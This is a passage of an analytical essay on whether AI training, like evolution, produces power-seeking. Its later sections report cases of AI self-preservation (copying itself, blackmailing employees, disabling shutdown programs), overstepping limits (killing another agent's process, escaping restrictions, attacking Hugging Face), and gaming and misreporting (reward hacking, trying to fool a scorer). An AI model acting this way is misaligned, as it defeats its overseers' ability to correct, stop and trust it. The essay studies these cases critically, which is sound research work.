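### Pope's case against arguing from evolution

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) responds to people who expect AI to become much more capable very suddenly, at which point the methods that had kept it safe would stop working. They point to humans, whose abilities grew enormously while their brains hardly changed. Pope thinks this happened because of a peculiarity of evolution. For most of history, nearly everything an individual learned was lost when it died, until culture allowed people to pass some of it on. If a brain makes two small adjustments per second, it makes about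 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learned was passed on, he calculates, human knowledge would have grown about 100,000 times faster through culture than through genes.

No developer trains a machine this way, by running billions of steps of learning, deleting the result, making one slight change to the starting point and beginning again.

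Pope makes a related argument about motives rather than abilities. People often argue that because evolution selected humans for having children, and humans now use contraception, training a machine for one goal can produce another. Pope objects that nobody trained a human in the ancestral environment and then released him into the modern one. People learn all their lives, so an ancient forager and a modern office worker are two separate training runs on different data. Pope's comparison suggests explaining a company director's ambition by the forty years in which competing kept winning him promotions, rather than by a forager's brain with no band to keep him in check.

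This is a good point about what people learn, but it doesn't apply to the circuitry that rewards them. For example, the office worker has inherited the forager's taste for rich food. If humans also inherited a reward for having influence, the director's past promotions are only part of the explanation.

One difference between people and machines also counts against Pope. Developers often stop adjusting a network before they put it to use, so it meets new situations without any further reward. A person who found that half of all keys opened nothing would soon stop picking them up, but the key-collecting agent couldn't learn to stop because its training was over. In this respect, a machine in use is like a creature that selection shaped for one environment and now lives in another.

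Pope went further and argued that if we know what caused something in human evolution, and that cause is absent from AI development, we have no reason to mention evolution when forecasting AI. He imagined a car company whose cars explode because its owners use landmines as hubcaps. Those explosions give other carmakers no reason to worry about their fuel tanks. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, because we often know what caused a past case and exactly the same cause is rarely present in the new one.

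The objection is fair, but it matters less than either side suggests. Humans pursue things other than what natural selection selected for, and the key-collecting agent shows that ordinary machine training can produce the same kind of mismatch. Someone who worries about machines pursuing the wrong goals can therefore give up the argument from evolution without weakening their case much.

People also disagree about what the human example would show. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence was a great success by evolution's measure, since there are now so many of us. If clever species usually stopped reproducing, we should expect to find ruins left by earlier ones. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue, one speaker predicts that a superintelligent machine's goals will be nothing like what its makers trained it for. The other replies that people train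 networks for very specific tasks all the time, and it works. But a machine could do well at its task partly because it liked power, so this kind of success is little reassurance. Genghis Khan's ambition, for example, may have served his genes very well, but it harmed his neighbours.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

In 2022 Alex Turner argued that training a machine with reward does not normally make it want reward. If a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts litter in a bin, each press strengthens whatever in the network led it to do that, such as noticing a wrapper and steering towards it. Because the robot hasn't been aiming at the button, training hasn't strengthened any tendency to aim at it. If the robot later works out that it could press the button itself, it may have no interest in doing so. Similarly, a woman who loves her dog might refuse a drug that she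 knows would make her care only about the drug, because she would stop caring about the dog.

Turner supported this with an example from evolution. Selection for reproduction didn't produce people whose overriding aim is to reproduce, so we can't conclude that a trained system will aim at reward just because training selects for high reward.

Turner's argument makes one instrumental motive for power less likely. A machine that wanted reward above all would have good reason to control the people who hand it out. But his argument leaves an intrinsic liking for power as likely as before, because the robot could still come to like anything that training did strengthen, including collecting tools or keeping other robots away from the litter. Pope pointed out that the robot might also want to control the button so that it could stop anybody from changing what it cares about.

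A little mathematics shows what training can strengthen. Suppose the machine that fills the village's tank takes control of the electricity with probability p. Its average reward is R₁ when it does so and R₀ when it doesn't. In the simplest version of the training methods Turner had in mind, the average push towards taking control is proportional to

p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀)

where the push acts on the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). If the reward is the share of mornings when the tank is full, control raises it from 0.90 to 0.99, so the last factor is 0.09. When the machine takes control half the time, the whole expression is 0.0225. When it does so once in 1,000 attempts it is about 0.00009, or 250 times smaller. When the machine never takes control the expression is zero, and training can't directly strengthen the behaviour however useful it would be.

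Natural selection follows nearly the same formula. Suppose a share p of a population has some trait, and that children simply copy one parent. If people with the trait have an average fitness of w₁ and the others w₀, the share changes in one generation by

p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀)/w̄

where w̄ is the average fitness of everybody. In both cases a behaviour spreads if it pays better than the alternative and somebody already does it. This is probably the best reason to compare training with evolution. But the p in evolution describes a population, in which ambitious people increase and others decline, while the p in training describes one machine. The same numbers inside a network also affect many of its behaviours, so strengthening one can change others that never earned any reward.

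According to *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, Gwern disagreed with Turner and argued that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of learning methods. Turner's argument was about methods that make previously successful actions more likely. Some other systems predict how much reward each possible course of action would bring and choose the best, so they pursue reward, or at least their prediction of it, by design. Gwern seems right about those systems, and people sometimes plan this way too.

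Turner has since given up part of his argument. He had assumed that a machine would have no concept of reward early in training, so training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. By 2025 he recognised that language models learn from text about reward before anyone begins rewarding them. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. He doesn't count cheating as evidence of reward-seeking, because a program that passes a test by writing in the expected answers has found an unintended solution, which doesn't show that it wants reward for its own sake.

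Designers can also make a means into an end by mistake. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often combine what people ultimately want with their beliefs about how to get it. Suppose the villagers give the tank machine higher marks when it has plenty of spare parts and controls more valves, because they think this keeps the water flowing. They are then rewarding it for holding resources, whether or not the tank is full. This could give the machine something like an inborn liking for power.

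### Which likings a machine would need

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about AI, thinks that if designers take evolution's place in setting rewards, they could leave out most of the ones that make people vengeful or proud. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes his view that the brain has two subsystems. The learning subsystem starts with almost no knowledge, like an untrained network. The steering subsystem, mostly fixed at birth, supplies the goals and rewards that determine what the learning subsystem learns to do.

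Byrnes thinks that specific inborn reactions in the steering subsystem produce revenge, pride, affection and the sense of fairness. People usually seek revenge because they crave it, not because they have worked out that a vengeful reputation is useful, and they sometimes wreck their lives to get it. A machine for inventing better solar cells wouldn't need such a reaction. Byrnes adds that the strength of social drives differs greatly between typical people, autistic people and sociopaths, yet all three groups include smart and competent people. This is evidence that competence doesn't depend on any particular set of social drives. But designers could leave out compassion as well as revenge, and Byrnes worries that they won't know how to put compassion in.

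Byrnes also doubts that a desire for status as such could be inborn. Genes have to specify a reward using things the brain can detect without learning, such as a face or a human voice, and status is too abstract. He suggests an inborn reward more like pleasure in other people's approval, from which status-seeking, pride and respect for norms develop.

If he is right, an inborn desire for power in general is even less plausible. A herd of goats, a seat on the council and a bank account have nothing in common that a newborn's brain could recognise. Selection could have made certain signs of power pleasurable, such as other people giving way, with the rest learned. Evolution would then explain the basic motives behind Ruth's ambition, but how they combined would depend on her life in the village.

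Jacob Cannell, who debated this with Byrnes, thinks there is an inborn reward that is both general and simple. The real world, unlike a video game, rarely provides a score, so Cannell argues that anything able to learn in it needs a reward that is always available. He proposes curiosity and empowerment, meaning control over what happens next. He thinks these explain why children play and why people learn the value of money so fast. They would even explain the fear of death. A child isn't born with the concept of death, but when she learns it, she sees that death would end all her control.

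Cannell draws the strongest link between general competence and power, since he thinks a machine would almost have to have rewards like these to match the breadth of human abilities. It wouldn't matter much whether designers wrote the rewards or an automatic search found them. He also thinks a machine with only these rewards would be completely unsafe.

Byrnes accepts the need for curiosity but not for empowerment, because a curious machine that can plan will work out that control helps it find things out, and so can treat control as a means. He also thinks that in people the desire for status leads to the desire for control, while Cannell thinks the reverse. The evidence Cannell mentions is slightly against his own view. In Atari games and Minecraft, a measure of how much players learn fitted human behaviour better than empowerment did, and a measure of how varied their observations were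 did better still. Cannell notes that this may only reflect how the researchers approximated empowerment.

The success of language models is a problem for Cannell's argument too. They became broadly competent largely by predicting text, which provides feedback on every word, so their designers didn't have to add a liking for control to make up for scarce feedback. His argument is more convincing for a machine that has to learn by acting in the world, on tasks where success is rare.

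Designers who build in only curiosity will still want the machine to do something for them. Byrnes imagined a developer who rewards a machine for curiosity and for raising her bank balance. Cannell replied that once the machine became more capable than the developer, its best plan would tend to involve taking control of the account. Its motive for taking control would then be instrumental, though the rewards for curiosity and the balance were built in.

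### Persistence and difficult tasks

Yudkowsky and Soares also start from what a capable machine would need, but they focus on persistence. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* they argue that a machine couldn't cure ageing if it gave up at every obstacle. It would have to notice what it didn't know, design experiments and revise its plans, possibly for years. They expect companies to train machines for such tasks because the results are valuable, and they expect the training to favour machines that keep going. Their example is OpenAI's o1, which showed this sort of persistence in a computer-security contest even though it had trained on general puzzles and not on hacking.

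Yudkowsky and Soares think human wants arose in a similar way. Selection gave people separate desires for hot meals, sharper axes and popular friends, rather than a single desire for descendants with everything else as a means to it. These desires worked well enough, though none was for descendants. A machine could likewise end up with persistent wants that only roughly match its task. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the mismatch to do little harm until the machine becomes very intelligent. Its behaviour may then diverge sharply from what it was trained to do, just as human behaviour, after the invention of contraception, diverged from what selection had favoured.

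This is a good argument that training for hard tasks will produce persistence, but a persistent machine need not want power. It might take over a laboratory because it needs one, and hand it back when the experiments are finished. To conclude that it would want power for its own sake, we have to add that the separate things it learns to want include computers, money or access to buildings. That is more likely if the machine needs these in task after task, which brings us back to Ngo's argument that varied training favours whatever is useful nearly everywhere.

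Yudkowsky and Soares admit that some people lack tenacity, but doubt that anything could match humanity's achievements without some of it. But that tenacity may belong to an institution. A university can pursue a cure for a century even if none of its researchers is especially tenacious. Developers could perhaps divide a long project among machines that each do one short piece, so no single machine would need a lasting desire.

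### Selection among finished systems

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection would act on AI systems after training, through competition between companies and between armies. His argument doesn't depend on whether training resembles evolution or learning within a lifetime. Even if each developer trained its machines perfectly, those that were good at spreading would become more common.

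He relied on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin thought sufficient for natural selection. Individuals must vary, some must leave more copies than others, and the copies must resemble the originals. AI systems seem to meet all three. Developers make many kinds, customers adopt some and abandon others, and new versions inherit much from successful old ones. Generations could also be very short, so changes that take animals thousands of years might take machines days.

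Hendrycks expected this to favour selfishness, by which he meant behaviour that spreads a system at the expense of others, whatever its intentions. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a less careful rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has more options and will sometimes make more money, so other companies copy it. Agents that gain influence or make themselves hard to switch off would spread for similar reasons. People would hand over more decisions because they couldn't compete otherwise.

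Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions cover any process in which some variants leave more copies than others, even if a breeder decides which. But the selfishness that Hendrycks predicts is typical of blind selection, where nobody decides. Dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions and often produces the opposite of selfishness. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by killing the aggressive ones or refusing to breed from them.

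They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Current AI systems meet that standard, since GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself. AI development also differs from blind evolution because companies borrow ideas from their rivals, which leaves no clearly separate family lines, and because engineers make large planned changes as well as small random ones.

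A domesticated machine isn't necessarily safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select machines for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the result depends on what the breeders want.

They also deny that competition generally makes technology more dangerous. Flying became safer while airlines competed, because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators punish carelessness. They admit that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and nobody fully understands how it works, but they point out that breeders produced tame animals without understanding genes.

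The comparison with airlines depends on whether the harm falls on customers and whether people notice it. A plane crash kills the airline's own customers in public, but a machine that gains influence at other people's expense may please its customers, and the people it harms may not know why they are suffering. Breeders also had thousands of years to correct their mistakes and could see which animals were aggressive.

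A machine might also behave well only because it understands what people are selecting for. Boudry and Friederich answer that a machine would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so the objection assumes what it is meant to prove. Their answer works against someone who thinks selection alone creates selfishness. But training could have produced a liking for power, as it produced the liking for keys. If developers then removed only the machines that showed it, the ones that hid it would remain.

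Suppose a slightly selfish agent wins 5 per cent more customers in each generation than an honest one, and that people detect and withdraw a share d of the selfish agents. For each copy an honest agent leaves, a selfish one leaves 1.05 × (1 − d). This is below 1 when d is above about 0.048, so the selfish agents will decline if people catch at least one in 20. If their advantage were 50 per cent, people would have to catch more than a third of them. These numbers are made up, and Hendrycks and his critics would need to measure the real advantage and the real rate of detection.

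Hendrycks would be right if an agent's spread depended mostly on its own success at gaining money and influence, if people couldn't detect selfishness or had too much to lose by acting on it, and if these conditions lasted for many generations. Boudry and Friederich would be right if people kept deciding which machines to copy, could recognise the dangerous ones and had enough incentive to reject them. Boudry and Friederich agree that machines would be very dangerous if they escaped human control and copied themselves in competition with one another, which they call going feral. Even then, they think intelligent machines might plan their own development rather than leave it to blind selection.

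Machines that help design their successors fall between these cases. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that people will keep control at first by deciding which machines get computing power, and so which lineages grow. But the traits of later systems would also depend on how good earlier ones were at designing and spreading their descendants. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models human and AI populations under natural selection and finds that selection can favour a mixture of helpful and self-directed behaviour, because the mixture grows faster in the long run than either alone. So selection among machines needn't lead to pure selfishness, even when nobody is breeding them.

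Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a more basic reason to doubt that machines will want to dominate. Living things have to keep themselves alive, and evolution gave them inner signals that stand in for natural selection. An animal spits out a poisonous berry because it tastes bitter, before the poison can kill it. A language model doesn't have to find food or avoid poison. It produces answers for people and takes its goals from their requests, so Heylighen thinks it lacks any drive for survival or dominance. Nothing in ordinary training does correspond to starving, but a machine can acquire a liking for something it doesn't need to survive, as the key-collecting agent did for keys.

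### How selection and gradient training differ

Neural networks today learn mainly by gradient descent, which calculates how each of a network's adjustable values affects its score, then changes them all slightly to improve that score. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls this the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. Gradient descent differs from natural selection in several ways that affect how likely training is to produce an intrinsic drive for power.

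Natural selection adjusts genes, which influence how a brain grows and what it finds rewarding. Genes can't specify whether a person should befriend a particular neighbour, so they may at best produce a general liking for allies. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters that produce a network's behaviour. A network can therefore learn that spare computers help with one kind of problem and not another, without developing a general preference for having more computers. This makes a general drive for power somewhat less likely. The difference is smaller if the network has to deal with tasks it has never seen, because it can't have learned a separate rule for each.

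Training also corrects behaviour more directly than natural selection does. Natural selection depends on how many descendants a person leaves over her whole life, so a liking for power can survive many foolish quarrels if it leads to more descendants overall. Developers can score each answer or action, and penalise a machine for a single occasion when it took more than it needed. This too makes a drive for power less likely, provided that taking too much lowers the reward or somebody notices it.

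The advantage shrinks as tasks get longer. If a machine works for a week and receives one score at the end, the score can reinforce everything it did that week, including any hoarding that didn't help. Long projects with a single reward are more like a human life in this way, and a machine trained on them is more likely to come to like whatever usually accompanies success.

Our ancestors competed with one another to survive and reproduce, and power is especially useful against a rival who is also trying to get it. Ordinary gradient training adjusts a single network a little at a time. The network has no rivals for resources, and it doesn't leave more descendants by keeping itself running, so one of the main reasons selection would favour a drive for power in animals is missing. Developers can reintroduce competition by training agents against each other, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced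 AI* notes that interaction with other adaptive agents can strengthen the selection pressures on them. If Hendrycks is right, the market might also reintroduce competition among finished systems.

Finally, people choose what to reward in training, whereas nobody chose what natural selection would favour. They can make a drive for power less likely by rewarding machines for asking permission and for giving back resources they no longer need. They can also make it more likely without rewarding power directly. For example, if a company trains an agent to increase the company's profits over many simulated years, gaining money, customers and influence will nearly always help the agent score better.

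## Whether language models seek power, and from what motive

A machine rewarded for making money may come to like whatever makes money, but a language model might come to like power more directly, by reading about it. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of books, articles and conversations, a stage called pre-training. Learning how ambitious people behave helps the model predict what Macbeth does after he meets the witches, or how a politician answers a rival. It can then use that knowledge to act as an ambitious person would.

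Learning from human writing complicates the evolutionary argument, which compares training with natural selection to judge whether training also favours power. If evolution gave people a drive for power and they wrote about what it made them do, a model could copy the drive from their writing even if power never earned the model any reward. It could also do so if people learn to love power in the way Mill described, because a biography of Napoleon is much the same whether he was born ambitious or became so. An ambitious language model would therefore be poor evidence that training works like evolution or that human ambition is inborn.

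People have also written about monks, contented gardeners and officials who were glad to retire, so a model could just as well copy those people. They have written many stories about computers that refuse to be switched off, and a model that copied one would be imitating something that none of our ancestors did.

After pre-training, developers turn the model into an assistant by showing it good answers and rewarding it for doing tasks well. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", from pre-training. Researchers believe the later training mostly selects among these personas and does less to give the model a new goal. Amodei thinks power-seeking could be one of the personas. Some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than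 anything a mastermind might achieve, and a model could have a similar personality. It would then have an intrinsic motive for power, or at least act convincingly as if it had one.

### Where a model's interest in power might come from

Suppose villagers give a language model the job of keeping their water tank full, and it asks for control of the electricity. It might be imitating a character who always wants to be in charge. Reinforcement learning might have trained it to seek control as a subgoal, because getting control usually led to reward. Or it might have worked out that controlling the electricity would keep the tank full.

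The request would look the same in each case, but the model should react differently when circumstances change:

| Source of the request | Control stops being useful | The task changes | Someone tells the model to defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a character | It keeps asking while the situation suits a power-hungry character | It asks if the new task suggests such a character, whether or not control would help | It stops if the order suggests a loyal character, but may continue if it suggests a rebel |
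| Rewarded subgoal | It keeps asking, at least for a while | It asks if the new task offers things like those it gained in training | It stops if training rewarded deference more strongly |
| Reasoning from the task | It stops once it knows | It asks only if control helps with the new task | It stops if it treats the order as part of the job, but may continue if it treats the order as an obstacle |

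An order to defer is the least informative of these changes, because a model with any of the three motives might obey or disobey it. Making control useless is much more informative, since only the model that reasons from its task should then lose interest. To separate the other two, the villagers could describe the model's role as a humble caretaker instead of a commander and change nothing else. This should greatly affect the behavior of a model that imitates characters and have much less effect on one that learned to like control through reward.

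A real model may well combine all three. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk at the research organisation METR, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that pre-training gives models human concepts such as sacrifice and the collective, while reinforcement learning makes them pursue goals creatively. She compared this to people, who have evolved instincts and a general ability to plan. That ability helped our ancestors achieve many goals, and people now use it to become senators or make a million dollars. On this view, a model could get the idea of seizing power from novels, the persistence to attempt it from reinforcement learning, and the reason from its task.

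### Whether many tasks teach one lesson

Amodei also considers an argument, similar to one Ngo made in 2022, that training on varied tasks will make a model seek power because power helps with nearly all of them. The model might "generalize the lesson" by acquiring either a tendency to seek power for its own sake or a way of reasoning that leads it to seek power as a means to whatever task it has.

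Amodei objects that people mistake this argument for a proof. He has found it very hard to predict how training across millions of situations will generalise, and he says people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often neat stories about it turn out to be wrong. He also thinks the argument assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal and derives everything else from it. Real models have many humanlike motives, and developers can teach them how to do a job as well as what to achieve.

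Amodei uses these objections against the claim that training must produce power-seeking. They are good objections, but they apply equally to confidence that it won't. He accepts a weaker version of the worry, in which models develop many strange behaviours for many reasons, some of these behaviours persist, and some of the persistent ones are destructive. Such a model might be destructive without any drive for power, for example because it concludes that it is inside a video game whose aim is to defeat every other player.

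The argument from varied tasks also depends on there having been power to gain in training. Long projects on a computer do offer some, such as passwords, extra machines and help from other agents.

In *What Futures Do AI Models Want?*, Gundlach (2026) asked several language models about running an AI company, giving away charitable funds and the long-term future. The models generally preferred a world with several centres of power to one dominated by a single AI, and they mostly rejected bargains with rogue AIs. However, some endorsed sabotage by AI systems to stop a perceived threat from other AI. The models were also fairly comfortable with people handing decisions to machines if human welfare rose enough. This was a small exploratory test, designed to cost less than $20, and it measured only the models' stated preferences, which may differ from how they would act.

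### Hinton's argument and the prompts behind the stories

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks that models already want to survive. In a lecture in London in July 2025, he described a chatbot that learned another version would replace it and copied itself to the new server. He said the chatbot really didn't want to be shut down.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) traces this story to a test by Apollo Research, a group that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI. The testers had told the chatbot that it must advance renewable energy "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered. They then gave it a company email explaining that the company no longer wanted to advance renewable energy and was therefore shutting the chatbot down. The email also spelled out how the chatbot could copy itself. When the magazine asked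 Hinton about this, he said he had based his remarks on a paragraph in a report that Anthropic published with its Claude 4 models.

Hinton also gave a version of Omohundro and Bostrom's instrumental argument, saying that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals will realise that it has to survive to achieve the goals people give it. This doesn't imply that models "want to survive like we do", as Hinton adds.

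The Apollo test supports the instrumental argument and little else, because the system's only goal was renewable energy and copying itself served that goal. The testers didn't tell it to copy itself, so it had to make a small inference, but they had removed every competing consideration and made the means easy to find. They could have tested whether it also valued survival for its own sake by telling it that the new version would pursue renewable energy even better. If it reasoned only from its task, it should then have let the new version take over.

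Melanie Mitchell, who had argued against Bengio in the 2023 debate about AI, told Quanta Magazine that people don't behave as Hinton's argument predicts. Someone who goes to fetch a coffee doesn't start accumulating resources so that nobody can stop her. This is true, and Ngo had made a similar point about ordering ten coffees. But people do take precautions when a job is long and somebody is likely to interfere. Mitchell's example shows that an intelligent agent need not carry the reasoning to extremes, but it doesn't show how far a model will carry it on a difficult task.

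The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo thinks that to care about surviving, a system must have a body that it constantly has to maintain and could fail to maintain. He imagined a robot that loses its skills if it doesn't use them but overheats if it does. Such a robot might ask to put off a job until the next day. A language model has nothing comparable at stake, because saying the wrong word doesn't damage it.

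Hinton's argument doesn't depend on the machine caring, in Di Paolo's sense, about its survival. Quanta Magazine concludes that the argument fails on Di Paolo's view because survival has to be the core goal and can't be a subgoal. That seems right about caring in his sense, but Russell's coffee robot had no stake in its own existence and still had a reason to stop people from switching it off. If Di Paolo is right, a language model can't have an intrinsic drive to survive, but it could still take control of a server because its task required one.

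The magazine also argues that companies benefit from frightening stories because the stories make their products look powerful. That is a good reason to read the prompts before believing the stories, but it isn't evidence of how models behave under other prompts. Mitchell herself said that releasing these systems into the real world with access to people's bank accounts could be catastrophic even if they were only playing a role.

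### Blackmail and stories about machines

In 2025 Anthropic tested what models would do if they faced replacement. According to Amodei, when Claude learned in one such experiment that it was about to be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. The leading models from other companies often did the same.

A model that uses blackmail to prevent its shutdown may have wanted to finish its work, may have been rewarded in training for persisting when something threatened to end a task, or may have recognised a familiar plot and followed it. Anthropic later investigated the last possibility. The News International's *Anthropic paper reveals Sci-Fi's role in AI self-preservation behaviors* (2026) reports that the company linked such blackmail to internet stories about machines that protect themselves. Conventional training, in which a model learns from people's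 ratings of its answers, reduced the rate of misconduct from 22 to 15 per cent. Training on invented stories about AI systems that act ethically reduced it by a factor of three or more.

This is good evidence that stories influence how models behave under threat, but weaker evidence that stories caused the blackmail. A model that used blackmail only as a way to finish its task might learn from the new stories that a decent assistant doesn't blackmail people, and stop for that reason. To show that the original stories were the cause, researchers would have to remove them from the pre-training data and see whether the blackmail disappeared.

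Critics of these experiments say that the researchers set traps by creating situations where bad behaviour is the obvious next step. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was in a test, but there is some evidence against the idea that models misbehave only because they recognise a staged situation and play along. A model that misbehaved to please its testers should behave better when it believes that nobody is evaluating it. When Anthropic's researchers altered a test model's internal workings to make it believe this, it behaved worse.

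### Shutdown tests and unclear instructions

In a more controlled kind of test, researchers give a model a simple task and then a chance to prevent its own shutdown. Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risk, reported that models actively resisted being switched off in such tests. Other researchers reanalysed the results and blamed unclear instructions. When a model is told to solve some problems and then told that a program will stop it before it finishes, it is unclear whether the user cares more about the solutions or the shutdown.

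*Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań*, an October 2026 report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, describes a recent test by Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety organisation. Fangcun gave the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a series of mathematics problems on a simulated computer. While it was working, the model received a warning that the next problem would trigger a program that would end its run. It could accept this or change the program. The model disabled the shutdown in 39 per cent of trials when it received only the warning, and in 2.56 per cent when the researchers also told it clearly to allow the shutdown.

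A single clear instruction made the interference about fifteen times rarer. Models with a strong desire to keep running should have disobeyed it more often, so unclear instructions probably explain most of the 39 per cent. The remaining 2.56 per cent might come from a weak desire, or from the careless mistakes that models make with many instructions.

But obedience doesn't show what the model would otherwise have wanted. It would be more informative to compare cases where staying on helps the model finish its work with cases where it doesn't. Suppose the shutdown warning comes after the model has finished its last problem. If it was trying to finish its work, it should now leave the shutdown program alone. If it still disabled the program about as often, that would suggest it had a habit of removing such programs or a liking for staying on.

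Another of Fangcun's findings is more troubling, although it attracted less attention than the shutdown test. In one long task, the model stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory on the computer, despite a clear instruction not to interfere with that program. The memory it took was useful for the task, so the motive was probably instrumental, but the case shows that the model doesn't always follow clear instructions. Fangcun also judged the model safer in many respects than DeepSeek's earlier ones.

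### What a model learns from cheating

Models often find ways to get a high score without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. An experiment described by Amodei suggests that the effects of reward hacking can depend on how a model interprets it. Anthropic told Claude not to cheat, then trained it on tasks where cheating was possible and rewarded. These tasks came from the company's actual training and were not invented for the experiment. Claude learned to cheat and also began to behave destructively in other ways. Amodei says that Claude had decided it must be a "bad person" and acted accordingly.

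Anthropic stopped the destructive behaviour by instructing the model to cheat whenever it could and explaining that this would help the researchers find faults in the tasks. Training still rewarded cheating, but Amodei thinks the model could now cheat and still regard itself as good.

This could not have happened to the agent that collected keys, because it had no idea of what good or bad agents are like. A reward may strengthen a language model's picture of itself as well as the action it took. If that is right, rewarding the tank machine for taking over pumps could have different results depending on whether developers had allowed it to. With permission, it might learn that it may use pumps when the villagers agree, but if it had been forbidden, it might learn that it is the sort of machine that takes what it wants.

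Amodei's explanation, which appeals to the model's self-image, is an interpretation, and there may be a simpler one. A model rewarded for breaking a rule may just learn to give rules less weight, which it can't learn if there was no rule to break. Either way, the experiment shows that we can't predict what goals a model will acquire from a list of what it was rewarded for. The experiment concerned misconduct in general, though, and a model that misbehaves need not seek power.

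### The attack on Hugging Face

The most detailed evidence about models' motives comes from an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer programs, using tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

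METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what its researchers found in six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of what agents did and wrote while reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of the public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

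Each agent had to break into a program through one particular weakness, which the designers of the test estimate is impossible for 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. Within hours the agents had found another way to get the answers. But they believed that a scorer would read their records and reject any answer they had obtained improperly, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they already had.

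METR studied the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

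The main motive of around 60 per cent of these agents was to get information about the scorer or access to it. For roughly 30 per cent, it was to get solutions or earlier records. These figures are rough because other AI agents classified the motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

### Whether the agents wanted more than a high score

The main motives in this list are instrumental, since the agents wanted information about the scorer in order to pass. The 66 agents with a broader interest in infrastructure and passwords are harder to explain. Cotra, who took part in the investigation, told Patel that the agents did many things for "broad, opportunistic, instrumental convergence-type reasons". For example, they worked hard to get better internet access because it might help the group in some way they couldn't yet specify.

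An agent that gathers power without a definite plan doesn't necessarily want power for its own sake, as Gwern pointed out about savings. These agents didn't understand the scorer they faced, so it was sensible to increase what they could do in general, as a reserve. To show that they wanted power for its own sake, one would have to find them keeping or seeking control after they knew it couldn't help them.

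One agent came close to providing such a case. It coordinated hundreds of others and hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to the programs in the test. It sent other agents to look for a connection, but they found none. METR reports that the coordinating agent then seemed to lose interest in the attack, as we would expect if its motive were instrumental. But its record ends shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of time instead.

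Other agents gave up their own chance to act so that the rest could learn something. They volunteered for experiments on the scoring process that could end their run or make them fail their task. One still had a large computing budget left when the others urged it to finish early. It agreed, reasoning that its chance of passing was probably already close to zero. Another agent called off a different experiment because it estimated that the experiment would help in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, with perhaps more than a 20 per cent risk of ruining the agent's own task.

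An agent that wanted to survive or stay in control for its own sake should have been much more reluctant to end its run. These agents valued their remaining time mostly for what they could still achieve in it, which fits Hinton's argument better than it fits his remark about wanting to survive as we do. They may still have wanted power for the group. A soldier who dies to enlarge an empire gives up his own power, but that doesn't mean he is indifferent to power.

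Training may have contributed too. According to Cotra's account of OpenAI's report, the company had trained agents to collaborate through an approved tool. Some earlier training runs had apparently also rewarded agents for setting up unapproved message boards and for breaking out of their restricted environments. This would explain why agents so readily joined a message board when they found one. It can't explain the whole attack, because the agents hadn't attacked Hugging Face in training, so they seem to have combined rewarded habits with new plans.

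Patel raised the possibility that the agents were imitating hackers. A task about hacking might have triggered what the model had learned about how hackers behave, and since the agents were nearly identical, they would all have taken on the same role. Cotra replied that the investigation had found no particular evidence for this. She mentioned another case from OpenAI's report, in which an agent was given a biology task that was impossible because a tool it needed was missing or broken. That agent also escaped its restrictions and cheated, which suggests that the impossibility of the tasks mattered more than the theme of hacking. But this is only one case, and nobody can rerun the July test with different tasks because OpenAI has withdrawn the main model from use.

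The agents also knew that they were breaking the rules. Their instructions allowed only one method, and many wrote that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were attacking anyway. A few held back. One refused to join, and another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset and ask for access, because it saw this as unwanted contact or manipulation.

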